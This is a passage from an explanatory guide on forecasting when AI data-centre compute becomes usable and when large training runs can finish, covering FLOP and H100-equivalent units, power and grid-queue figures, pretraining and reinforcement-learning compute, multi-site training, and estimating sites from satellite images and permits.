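# Forecasting when AI training compute becomes usable, and when a training run can finish

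## The question, the units and the model in outline

Forecasting usable training compute means estimating when the machines for a large AI training run will be ready, and from that, when the run can finish. A training run is the long computation that produces an AI model. Thousands of specialised chips process text, images or other data in batches, adjusting the model's internal numbers after each one to improve its outputs. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, takes one or more buildings full of chips, often for months.

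A developer can't train a model on its chips until it has a building with power to run them. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has described a similar problem. Tom's Hardware quotes him on chips "sitting in inventory that I can't plug in" for want of "warm shells", meaning data-centre buildings already supplied with power and water. The date on which a training run of a given size can finish therefore depends on when the building and its electricity are ready, and on how fast the machines run once they work.

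### Units

The unit of computing work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The total work a training run needs is a number of FLOP. FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, is a speed, and it differs from FLOP as kilometres per hour differ from kilometres.

A chip's peak FLOP/s is the speed on its data sheet. The figure depends on the number format, because chips calculate faster with 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones. It also depends on whether the speed is quoted "with sparsity", as manufacturers often do. This assumes that the chip can skip many of the zeros in its data, and it doubles the figure for Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents the research institute's database of AI data centres, uses the 8-bit speed without sparsity because, as far as Epoch knows, most frontier training runs work that way. No run reaches the peak, because chips wait for data from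 memory and from each other, and the run has to restart from a saved copy when parts fail. Utilisation is the fraction of peak FLOP/s that the run achieves.

Clusters contain different chips, so forecasters measure their capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e). They divide a site's peak speed by 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the 8-bit peak of one Nvidia H100. Two sites with the same H100e count can still train at different speeds, for instance if one has a slower network.

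Outsiders can often estimate a site's electricity better than its chips, so power figures need equal care. IT power is what the servers, network and storage draw. Facility power adds cooling, lighting and electrical losses. For Nvidia's GB200 servers at full load, Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 1.53 to get server power, then by 1.14 to get IT power, then by 1.4 to get facility power, for a combined factor of 2.44. A facility of one gigawatt (GW, a thousand megawatts, MW) therefore delivers only about 410 MW to the chips, and reading "one gigawatt" as chip power overstates the computing by the same factor.

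Sites with the same power can also differ in compute. In Epoch AI's listing, the largest site by IT power is Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, with 1,037 MW and 818,000 H100e. SpaceXAI's (formerly xAI's) Colossus 2 in Memphis has less power, 946 MW, but more compute, 1.11 million H100e. Amazon fills its sites with chips of its own design, which Epoch estimates provide less 8-bit speed per megawatt.

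A site is energised when it has a live power supply, from the grid or from its own generators. When Cleanview, which tracks energy and data-centre projects, described Colossus 2, the site had no utility power and got its electricity from gas turbines. By mid-May 2026 it had an estimated 59 turbines, with about 1.3 GW of generating capacity.

Large sites open in stages. A block of capacity is a building or phase that comes into use as a unit, and its ready date is the day it can run training jobs, with power, cooling, chips and network all working. At Stargate Abilene, a Texas campus that OpenAI uses, Epoch AI counted two working buildings with 206 MW of IT power in an entry for 24 March 2026. Two more buildings looked complete but were not fully operational. The figure for the campus has since risen to 824 MW.

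### The model in one line

The simplest form of the forecast is a division and an addition:

**finish date = ready date + compute needed ÷ usable speed**

Usable speed is peak FLOP/s multiplied by utilisation. Epoch's *What you need to know about AI data centers* divides training compute by speed for a deliberately unrealistic case, training xAI's model Grok 4 on a 2024 iPad Pro. Grok 4 took around 500 trillion trillion operations (5 × 10²⁶ FLOP) to train, and the iPad's AI circuitry performs about 38 trillion operations a second, so the tablet would need some 400,000 years, even at full speed with unlimited memory. Epoch estimates that the cluster used to train Grok 4 had about 100,000 H100e. A cluster of that size would take 29 days at peak speed, or about 97 days at 30% utilisation, a figure assumed here only for illustration.

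All three inputs are harder to estimate than they look in the formula. A campus with several buildings has several "ready dates", often months apart, because each building is ready only when the last of its power, cooling, chips and network is in place. "Compute needed" depends on the model the developer plans to build, which developers seldom disclose, and it leaves out the experiments and abandoned attempts that use the same machines.

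Estimating "usable speed" requires guessing both utilisation and access. The formula assumes that the whole cluster is used for one run, but the same chips may also be serving customers' requests, or a company other than their owner may be using them. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, SpaceXAI owns the chips at that site, which is also in Memphis, but Anthropic signed an agreement in May 2026 to use all of them. The formula also assumes constant speed, so if new blocks join a run partway through, the forecaster has to add up the compute day by day instead.

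### Why the fastest cluster need not finish first

Researchers usually compare clusters by peak speed. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) does so, and finds that the performance of the leading machines doubled every nine months. Ranking clusters by peak speed is a poor way to predict which cluster will finish a training run first, because it leaves out when each one starts.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast that Colossus 2 would have 1.4 million H100e in 2026, and that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin would have 5 million when complete in September 2027. As an example based on these forecasts, suppose that cluster A has 1.4 million H100e and is ready on the last day of 2026, that cluster B has 5 million and is ready at the end of September 2027, and that both run at 30% utilisation.

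| Cluster | Peak capacity | Ready date | Finish date, run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP | Finish date, run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.4 million H100e | 31 December 2026 | 11 March 2027 | 26 November 2028 |
| B | 5 million H100e | 30 September 2027 | 20 October 2027 | 12 April 2028 |

Whether cluster A or cluster B finishes a training run first depends on the size of the run, so it can't be determined from their peak speeds alone. B is more than three and a half times as fast as A, but on a run ten times the size of Grok 4's, A finishes seven months earlier. B needs only 20 days for that run, but A finishes long before B can start. On a run a hundred times the size of Grok 4's, B finishes first because A would take almost two years.

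The example leaves out the real Fairwater's phased opening. Epoch expected the first phase to open in March 2026, eighteen months before completion, and a developer with access to that phase could start early. Epoch notes that companies often leave such stages out of their announcements and publish only the final size.

### From announced gigawatts to working chips

A headline about gigawatts can refer to any of five conditions, and only capacity in the last of them can train a model.

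| Figure | What has happened | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Announced or requested | A company has published a plan or applied for a grid connection | Land, finance, grid studies, equipment |
| Contracted | A customer has signed with a utility or landlord | The building, and sometimes any duty to proceed |
| Under construction | Builders are at work on the site | Power, cooling, chips |
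| Energised | The site has a live supply | Some or most of the chips, the network |
| Filled with working chips | The machines can run jobs | Time on them that no one else is using |

These figures can be far apart, as they are in Texas. The state's main grid operator, ERCOT, publishes its queue of large customers, about 90% of which is data centres. Pablo Vegas (2026), in *ERCOT Update*, put the requests at about 474 GW as of June 2026. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* breaks down April's total of 445.8 GW. Applicants had submitted no studies for 321 GW, another 93.7 GW was under review, and 22 GW had met the study requirements. ERCOT had cleared another 3.2 GW that was not yet running, and had seen 5.9 GW in operation, a little over 1% of the total.

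Even 5.9 GW is a high estimate of the power in use, because it counts each site at the highest consumption ERCOT has ever recorded there. ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) also adds up each site's peak within a single month, and by that measure sites were using only 3.9 GW of the about 9 GW with permission to energise.

Capacity described as "contracted" can carry very different obligations. Stan Blackwell (2026), in a letter to the regional grid operator PJM, describes the three contracts that Dominion Energy, the utility that serves Virginia's data centres, signs in sequence with each customer. The first pays for an engineering study and leaves the customer free to walk away. The second reserves capacity, and a customer who then cancels must reimburse Dominion's spending. The third is the agreement to supply electricity. In July 2025 the three stages held 30.1, 7.1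 and 9.8 GW. Dominion's usual headline figure is the sum, 47 GW, but nearly two-thirds of that was in the first stage, which obliges nobody to build anything. Dominion forecast data-centre demand of 16.6 GW by 2046, and the actual peak in 2025 was 4 GW. Part of the gap between contracted capacity and demand would exist even if every project were built, because customers contract for a maximum and draw less.

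The same gap appears in company accounts. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported about 3.7 GW of contracted power and 1.5 GW of active power in *Record Second Quarter Revenue and Revenue Backlog Highlight Unprecedented Demand* (2026).

Counts of capacity under construction vary with what they include. According to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), the data firm Sightline Climate found 5 GW under construction worldwide for opening in 2026, and up to 11 GW more that companies had announced for that year with no sign of construction. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, reply that the two largest cloud companies alone have more than 5 GW under construction in the United States, and that most of the supposedly delayed capacity never had a realistic 2026 date. They write for SemiAnalysis, which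 sells a rival dataset, so they have a commercial interest in the answer. Still, they are right that a tracker that takes every press release at face value will find many apparent delays. Lloyd Arnold (2026), in *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed*, counts over 23 GW under construction worldwide, but that total is not limited to sites due in 2026, so it doesn't settle the dispute.

A building can also be standing long before it is usable. The cloud company Nebius had promised 100 MW at its New Jersey campus by the end of 2025, but Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate from satellite images that about 25 MW was energised in mid-December. The claim for Colossus 2 was 1 GW, but Tom's Hardware reported in January 2026 that satellite images showed only 350 MW of cooling, and Epoch AI put the site's IT power at 239 MW that month. By 15 June, Epoch AI's estimate was at least 830 MW for the servers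 alone, so the claim was more premature than unfounded, but five months is a large error in a forecast of finish dates.

### Who makes these forecasts

Epoch AI studies how much AI compute exists, where it is and when more will arrive, and publishes the results for researchers and policymakers. Independent forecasters of AI progress tend to start by asking when someone could train a model with, say, ten times the compute of today's largest, and they use data centres as evidence.

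Grid operators and utilities need to know how many megawatts customers will draw each year so they can build enough lines and power stations without building too many. ERCOT's new joint study of large projects will allocate megawatts to each project for every year from 2028 to 2032. Dominion relies mostly on statistical models fitted to metered consumption since 2013. It averages a high and a low scenario and checks the result against signed contracts. Neither organisation has reason to care which chips a customer installs or whether the customer trains models.

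Investment analysts care about the date because rent and revenue start then. Knuhtsen and colleagues, for example, use delivery dates to predict whether cloud companies will meet their financial targets. As evidence of quality, they point out that their forecast of how much the big cloud companies will build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 changed by only about 1% in six months. This shows that the forecast is stable, but we can't check its accuracy until the end of 2026.

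### The procedure

No founding paper sets out a method for forecasting when a training run will finish, and the practice has no settled name. The following procedure combines parts of data-centre tracking, utility load forecasting and the theory of when to start a long computation.

1. Fix the compute that the run needs, in FLOP, and decide which machines can count towards it.
2. Estimate the power and the chips at each site from public evidence.
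3. Divide each site into blocks and give every block a ready date.
4. Add up the usable speed of the blocks over time until the accumulated compute reaches the total.
5. Check whether waiting for faster chips would bring the finish date forward.
6. Replace the single dates with probabilities.
7. For runs too large for any site now under construction, extrapolate from the pace at which companies have been adding capacity.
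8. If the question is about a model's release, add the time between the end of training and the launch.

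## How much compute the run needs and which machines count

### Estimating the total

Developers seldom disclose how much compute a planned run needs, so forecasters usually start from what past runs used. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to how the institute fills in its database of AI models, describes two main ways to estimate how much compute a past run used.

One is to count the operations. A model's internal numbers are called parameters, and it reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. This gives a widely used rule of thumb:

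**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens**

Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters on each token. The formula includes only these active parameters. Training a model with 4 trillion active parameters on 2,000 trillion tokens would take 4.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

The other way is to multiply the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and their utilisation. OpenAI reported that training its image model iGPT-L took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on one V100, an older Nvidia chip. At a peak of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 30%, that comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Epoch prefers to count operations where it can, because the hardware method usually requires guessing the utilisation. If a developer discloses too little for either method, Epoch compares the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute it knows.

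These estimates can be far off. Epoch grades each one "confident", "likely" or "speculative", meaning that it expects the true figure to be within a factor of 3, 10 or about 31, respectively, nine times out of ten. Its estimate for GPT-4 is graded "speculative". Even an error of a factor of 3 changes the finish date a lot. In the earlier example, cluster A took 70 days to complete the smaller run. It would take 209 days if the run needed three times as much compute, and 23 days if it needed a third as much.

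Grok 4's training run is still the largest with a public estimate. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. Extrapolating at that rate from Grok 4's release in July 2025 gives about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the largest models released at the end of 2026. Growth rates of four to six give a range of 4 to 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which doesn't account for error in the Grok 4 estimate.

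There appears to be no public estimate of training compute for the closed frontier models of 2026, whose developers keep their parameters and training details private. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the trend has held for the models that matter most. Companies sometimes give hints. Cursor, a coding-tool company that SpaceX acquired in 2026, writes in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that it is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using "10x more total compute". It doesn't give the baseline, so this is a ratio and not a compute target.

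A compute target extrapolated from the trend also assumes that runs will keep getting longer. Epoch AI has split the growth into faster chips (1.41 times a year), more chips (1.69 times) and longer runs (1.53 times). Runs can't keep getting longer at that rate once they approach a year, so a forecaster who extrapolates the total should check how long the run would take.

### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

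The target has two parts that use machines differently. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks such as fixing a bug. A program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely.

RL used to need little compute compared with pretraining, but this is no longer a safe assumption. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that the company scaled up RL by a factor of 20 on the same pretrained model, and used more compute after pretraining than the original developer had used to pretrain it.

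RL also takes longer per FLOP, because most of its computing goes into generating the attempts token by token, and chips reach lower utilisation on that than on pretraining. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses a utilisation of 15–35% for pretraining. For RL, it uses 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix. These figures are inputs to a cost model, not measurements, and the disagreement between the two RL ranges shows how little outsiders know about RL utilisation.

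The effect on the finish date is large. Suppose that pretraining needs 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, that the cluster has 1.4 million H100e, and that utilisation is 30% in pretraining and 10% in RL. If the cluster does one after the other, the run takes:

| RL compute, as a share of pretraining | Total FLOP | Days of pretraining | Days of RL | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 × 10²⁷ | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| 10% | 5.5 × 10²⁷ | 70 | 21 | 91 |
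| 50% | 7.5 × 10²⁷ | 70 | 104 | 174 |
| 100% | 10 × 10²⁷ | 70 | 209 | 279 |

In the last row, total FLOP has doubled but the time has quadrupled. A forecaster should therefore set separate targets for pretraining and RL, each with its own utilisation. The RL part is hard to extrapolate. Epoch AI points out that there is little public data on how RL scales, and that RL has probably become more efficient since OpenAI's first reasoning models.

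A new model can also need much less new compute than Epoch's total for it, because that total includes the pretraining of any base model the developer built on. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI used the same base, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and for 18 months its gains came only from RL and other work after pretraining. If this is right, anyone who assumed that each of these models needed a fresh pretraining run would have predicted finish dates that were too late.

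### How much of its compute a company can give to one run

The next step is to decide which machines can work towards the target. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using for all purposes at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Median estimate, million H100e | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
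| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The five developers' medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e of chips worldwide by then. If chips take three months to install, perhaps 16 million H100e were running. The five developers therefore probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, and OpenAI used 10–15%. Their share is likely to rise, since OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025, while the world's tripled in 2025.

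The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders don't know how these companies divide their chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that DeepMind gets about 46% of the chips Google has running, with a plausible range of 32% to 67%. The rest go to cloud customers and to products such as advertising. Meta also divides its chips between its laboratory and the systems that choose posts and advertisements.

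Renting out chips reduces the compute their owner can use. By mid-2026 SpaceX had around 1.4 million H100e at its two Memphis sites, but Epoch estimates that its agreement with Anthropic left about 1.1 million for SpaceXAI. SpaceX has also agreed to rent 110,000 chips, presumably equivalent to about 280,000 H100s, to Google from October 2026.

Even the compute that a developer controls goes mostly to work other than final training runs. In 2025, OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and development (R&D) and serving users. R&D includes experiments, generating artificial training data, and training models that are never released. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. They find 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they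 went public. Final runs probably take a larger share of FLOP than of spending, because chips sit idle more often between experiments than during a final run.

Such a share is an average over a year, so a short run can use a larger share of the fleet. If OpenAI kept its end-2025 fleet for a year, gave half to R&D, and gave 9.6% of that half to final runs, those runs would use an average of about 84,000 H100e. The same chip time could give one run 500,000 H100e for two months, enough for about 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP at 30% utilisation, or three times Grok 4's total. The developer can move chips from experiments to a final run and back. Moving them away from paying customers is harder, so the R&D half of the fleet is a better upper limit for a short run than the yearly average.

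### Spreading one run over several sites

A developer may have enough chips in total but not enough at any one site. Whether it can split the run across sites depends on what those sites must send each other.

The simplest way to share a run between sites is data parallelism. It works as follows:

1. Every site holds a complete copy of the model.
2. The developer divides the next batch of training text between the sites, in proportion to their speed.
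3. Each site works out how its part of the batch would change the parameters. The result, called the gradient, contains one number for every parameter.
4. The sites exchange and combine their gradients.
5. Every site makes the same change to its copy, and the next batch begins.

After every batch, the sites need to send each other data as large as the whole model. In a mixture-of-experts model, this means all the parameters, not only the active ones. The sites don't need to send each other the training text, because the developer can store it at each site in advance.

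This exchange is manageable inside one building. According to *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, links between chips in the same server carry hundreds of gigabytes a second and links between servers carry tens. The exchange is harder over long distances. *ScaleAcross* (2026) notes that a common protocol for moving data inside AI clusters doesn't naturally extend to long-distance networks. Developers can split a run in other ways, such as giving each site different layers of the model, but *PowerScale* (2026) describes this as inefficient and brittle over ordinary long-distance links.

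Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical network of data centres next to 23 existing gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 MW to spare, linked by a 4,800 km ring of fibre. The data centres would have 10 GW of power in total and a peak speed of 2 × 10²² FLOP/s, or about 10 million H100e. At 30% utilisation, they would complete a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about 100 days.

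The model in this example has 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active, and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. Epoch assumes batches of 1.1 billion tokens, so the run has about 1.8 million batches, and the sites must complete each one in 4.8 seconds to finish in 100 days. Epoch allows a quarter of a second per batch for the exchange, which would add at most 5%, or five days, to the run, even if the chips sat idle during it.

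Light in fibre takes about 24 milliseconds of that quarter of a second to cover 4,800 km. Sending the gradient takes nearly all the rest and requires a link of 6 petabits (6 × 10¹⁵ bits) a second between neighbouring sites, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. Epoch estimates that the fibre and switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

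The assumed batch size is more doubtful than the assumption that the network is affordable. Larger batches mean fewer exchanges, but beyond a certain size they stop making training much faster. Epoch extrapolates its figure of 1.1 billion tokens per batch from smaller experiments, while DeepSeek V3's batches had at most 63 million. With batches of that size, the imagined sites would have about 0.27 seconds for each batch, and the exchange would take almost as long as the computing. DeepSeek V3 trained on far less text, so its batches should be smaller, but the comparison still shows how far Epoch has to extrapolate.

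The same point helps explain why other researchers worry more about distance. *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (2026), a simulation study, warns that the delay over tens to hundreds of kilometres can significantly reduce utilisation. A delay of a few milliseconds hardly matters if the sites exchange gradients every five seconds, but matters much more if they exchange them several times a second.

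Developers have already trained large models this way over shorter distances. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 between nearby data-centre buildings, and Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* lists OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as another model trained across several clusters. In May 2025 Nvidia tested the approach on a 340-billion-parameter model, using two data centres 1,000 km apart.

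Sites can manage with much slower links if they exchange updates less often, but the resulting model may be worse. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes training a small language model across three supercomputers, which worked independently for up to 1,000 batches between exchanges. At that setting, communication added only 6% overhead. The system lost no data when sites dropped out. But after 20,000 steps the model had a perplexity (a measure of uncertainty about the next token, where lower is better) of 34.7, against 28.2 for a model trained in one place. A distributed run might therefore process all its tokens on schedule and still need more training to match the model the forecaster had in mind. The experiment was small, and a frontier developer might do better.

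RL is easier to spread out than pretraining. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes separate groups of machines, some generating attempts and others updating the model, with neither group waiting for the other. The machines that generate attempts need fresh parameters periodically, but they don't have to exchange gradients with each other after every batch. Sending the parameters quickly still helps, because training becomes less stable if the attempts come from an outdated version of the model. Even so, a developer could do much of this work on scattered chips that would be little use for pretraining.

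### Does AI need giant supercomputers?

Glenn Lockwood (2026) argues in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* that the largest clusters are no longer essential. He used to work on Microsoft's AI training clusters and now works for the data-storage company VAST. If he is right, the date when the largest site is ready matters much less than forecasters usually assume.

Lockwood's main evidence is a model OpenAI released in February 2025, evidently GPT-4.5, though he doesn't name it. Microsoft had built an enormous supercomputer for it. The model cost users 15 times as much per token as GPT-4o, and OpenAI withdrew it within months. OpenAI had great success with its first reasoning model, which Lockwood infers it trained on a smaller and older machine. He concludes that better methods now bring more progress than bigger models do. Companies are still building giant clusters mostly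 because they planned them years ago, when GPT-4 had just made scaling up look like the way to make progress. In data from a couple of dozen recent training runs, Lockwood also found that people seemed to prefer runs of hours or days on medium-sized clusters.

The growth of RL supports part of this argument. If most of the compute goes into generating attempts, a developer can use many separate sites, so its whole fleet matters more than its largest campus. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI spent 18 months on one base model, which also supports it.

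The evidence that pretraining has stopped growing is weaker. SemiAnalysis also reports that OpenAI has since fixed its problems with pretraining, which would let it scale up again. Cursor and SpaceXAI are training their much larger model from scratch, and they cite Colossus 2's million H100e as a reason to expect a big improvement. Lockwood doesn't say whose training runs he looked at, so they may not include any at the frontier. He describes his talk as part fact, part extrapolation and part editorialising. His account of how OpenAI trained the reasoning model is an inference from release dates and from what the companies didn't announce.

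He also accepts that giant clusters speed up training. A run that takes a month on 10,000 chips could take three days on 100,000, which spares the staff weeks of round-the-clock supervision and lets them discover a failed run sooner. That may not justify the price of a giant cluster, but it still affects when a run finishes.

The table shows how much the date would change if the calculation used Anthropic's whole fleet instead of the largest site. Anthropic is the example because Epoch has estimates for its total compute and for the Amazon sites it uses. All the calculations use the end-2025 figures, a pretraining run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and 30% utilisation.

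| Machines counted | H100e | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's Indiana campus alone | 470,000 | 207 |
| The Indiana campus and an Amazon site in Mississippi | 670,000 | 145 |
| Half of Anthropic's fleet | 595,000 | 164 |
| All of Anthropic's fleet | 1,190,000 | 82 |

Using the whole fleet would save four months, but Anthropic would have to stop serving its customers. With half the fleet, the run would take longer than on the two Amazon sites. Anthropic's fleet also mixes Amazon, Google and Nvidia chips, while large training runs are normally designed for identical chips. Using the two Amazon sites (second row) has problems too. Epoch thinks it likely but not certain that Anthropic has the Mississippi site to itself, and the two sites would need a very fast link.

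For pretraining, closely connected chips still have a clear advantage. A single campus has fewer links that can fail, and it can run methods that need more communication than data parallelism does. Epoch believes that training over thousands of kilometres is feasible, but expects companies to prefer single large campuses where they can get the power and to spread out where they can't. Microsoft is preparing for both. Its Fairwater sites each connect hundreds of thousands of chips in one network, and the company plans to link sites in different regions for large training runs.

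### One site, several sites or the fleet

Which machines to count depends on which kind of work takes up most of the chip time. The forecaster should compare the kinds of work by chip time rather than FLOP, because an operation usually takes longer in RL.

- **Model one site** if pretraining takes most of the time and the developer's largest site can finish it within a period that the developer would accept. This is also the best default if there is no evidence of fast links between sites.
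- **Model a cluster of sites** if the largest site is too slow, and the developer or its cloud provider has dedicated fibre between sites with similar chips. The fibre then needs a ready date like everything else, and the forecaster should add something for the exchange of gradients. Epoch's 5% is reasonable for a well-designed network, but too low if the batches are small.
- **Model the fleet** if most of the time goes into generating RL attempts or artificial training data. Only the part of the fleet that the developer can spare from its customers and experiments should count.

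If a run needs a lot of both pretraining and RL, the forecaster should base the pretraining dates on the site or cluster that will do it, then add the time RL will take on the available part of the fleet. If the developer is reusing an existing base model, only the RL remains, so the opening of a new giant campus may have little effect on the finish date.

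## Estimating a site's power and chips from public evidence

Outsiders can often count a data centre's cooling machines, even though they can't count its chips. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment gives a rough idea of the site's power, which limits how many chips it can run. Epoch AI has published its method for making this estimate. SemiAnalysis's paid dataset also draws on satellite images, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. That guide's author also worked on Epoch's satellite images, so the guide isn't a fully independent check on Epoch.

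### Finding the sites

Epoch learns about sites from company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases. It finds others by chance, as when its researchers noticed Amazon and Microsoft sites while searching an Ohio business park for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre. If they know only a site's county, they look through free satellite images for large areas of freshly cleared land, then compare the buildings with ones they already know. They confirmed Amazon's site in Madison County, Mississippi, because the buildings resembled the company's campus in Indiana.

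This search misses a lot of compute. Epoch estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's working AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%, based on the total in its database of chip sales. A forecaster would therefore have to multiply the listed sites' total by about 2.2 to estimate the world's compute, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.3. The gap matters less for a pretraining run on one campus than for RL, which can use scattered sites. The largest sites are easier to find because they attract the most news and are the easiest to see from above, but Epoch warns that the many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of compute.

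Epoch AI's latest totals cover 99 sites with 15.7 GW of IT power. The largest is now Colossus 2, after Epoch raised its figure for the site from 946 MW to 1,246 MW. Epoch adds a planned site only if construction has started and completion seems likely, so its projections mostly extend no more than two to three years ahead.

### Satellite images

Three kinds of equipment distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse:

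- Cooling units stand beside the building or on its roof. A cooling tower gets rid of heat by evaporating water, and has a few fans several metres wide. An air-cooled chiller is a box with many small fans, 24 of them on each unit at Stargate Abilene.
- Backup generators, usually diesel, form rows of narrow boxes along the building. They have no visible fans, which is how analysts tell them from chillers.
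- A substation, which connects the site to the grid, usually looks like a grey slab covered in metal frames and boxes. In China and the Gulf it may be indoors.

Free images from the European satellite Sentinel-2, at ten metres per pixel, can show land clearing and new roofs. Counting the fans on a chiller requires images at 30 centimetres per pixel or finer. The Federation of American Scientists says a recent high-resolution image costs hundreds to several thousand dollars.

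The size of a substation can also give a rough power figure. At Colossus 1, the Memphis utility had disclosed that one substation would supply 150 MW. A third substation on the site covered about the same area, which suggested another 150 MW, and the utility did announce that additional amount. This method only captures grid power, and a substation next to a data centre may serve other customers.

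Satellite images can't show whether a building contains chips, or which ones. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that Epoch cut its estimate for the finished Prometheus site from 1.2 to 1.0 million H100e after finding two errors. It had included a tent-like building that it learned from an industry expert wasn't for AI, and it had been wrong about which buildings held 129,000 H100s.

Active cooling equipment is a better sign that a building is running. Epoch AI's *Google Council Bluffs (East)* (2026) concludes from the vapour rising from five of the seven cooling towers at each of two buildings in Iowa that both were close to full capacity. Epoch AI's *Google Pryor (North)* relies on drone images of spinning fans, and its *Google Arcola* relies partly on the coloured streaks that moving fans leave in an image. These signs are evidence of heat, but they don't show whether the chips are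 training a model or answering customers' requests.

### Permits

Diesel generators pollute the air, so data centres normally need an air permit for them. The permit documents give the number of generators and the capacity of each, which multiply to give the total backup power. Companies often install enough to run the whole site at its peak, in which case backup power roughly equals facility power. But Epoch finds that backup power is sometimes much smaller, increasingly so at the largest AI sites.

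Permits can reveal expansion plans before there is anything to photograph. Indiana Public Media's *IDEM grants Google data center developers permits for additional emergency generators* (2026) reports that the state allowed 140 more generators at Google's Fort Wayne site, for a total of more than 175. In another notice, the Nebraska Department of Water, Energy, and Environment proposes to let a data centre add 44 generators and 16 cooling towers. The notice also lists two cells per tower, a detail an analyst would otherwise have to get from an expensive image.

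Building permits and related filings can include floor plans, the number of buildings and expected completion dates. At Abilene, a Texas filing gave Epoch the expected date for fitting out the second building's four data halls. Water permits seem to help less often, as Epoch AI's *Records* estimates water use for only 84 of 576 dated entries. Sites that recirculate their cooling water also use little of it, regardless of how much power they draw.

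A permit shows what a company is allowed to build, which can differ from what it builds. xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus 1, but aerial photographs taken in spring 2025 showed 35. Companies also revise or abandon projects after getting permits. Some local governments, especially outside the United States, don't put permit documents online.

### Company statements

Companies sometimes disclose the figures a forecaster needs. Crusoe, which built Stargate Abilene, published both the site's power and its number of chips. But companies also have reasons to make a project sound further along than it is.

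The data-centre company Khazna announced in April 2025 that the "steel structures" of its site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. An image from earlier that month showed that builders hadn't finished the foundations, and the visible steelwork was only nearing completion in August. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by the phrase. Khazna also postponed the opening from the third quarter of 2025 to December 2026, and the new date covers only a first phase.

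Even accurate statements can be ambiguous. Nvidia's GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 chips, and its NVL72 server contains 72 B200s, so "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" could refer to B200s, superchips or servers. Epoch finds that people in the industry usually mean 50,000 B200s. A figure in megawatts may also refer to average power use, which is typically 60–80% of capacity, so treating it as capacity would underestimate the site's size.

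### The formulas

Epoch fitted its cooling model to the specifications of hundreds of products. The inputs are the type of cooling unit, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it takes up, and the output is how much heat it can remove. Four formulas then lead from cooling to compute:

1. **IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead**
2. **Facility power = IT power × peak PUE**
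3. **Chip count = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)**
4. **H100e = chip count × peak 8-bit FLOP/s per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)**

| Factor | What it accounts for | Epoch's default |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling overhead | Heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling must also remove | None stated, but between 1 and the peak PUE |
| Peak PUE | Cooling, lighting and electrical losses at full load | 1.2 for large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon, 1.4 for others |
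| Server overhead | Processors, memory and networking inside the server | Calculated from data sheets for Nvidia chips; 1.53 for the GB200 |
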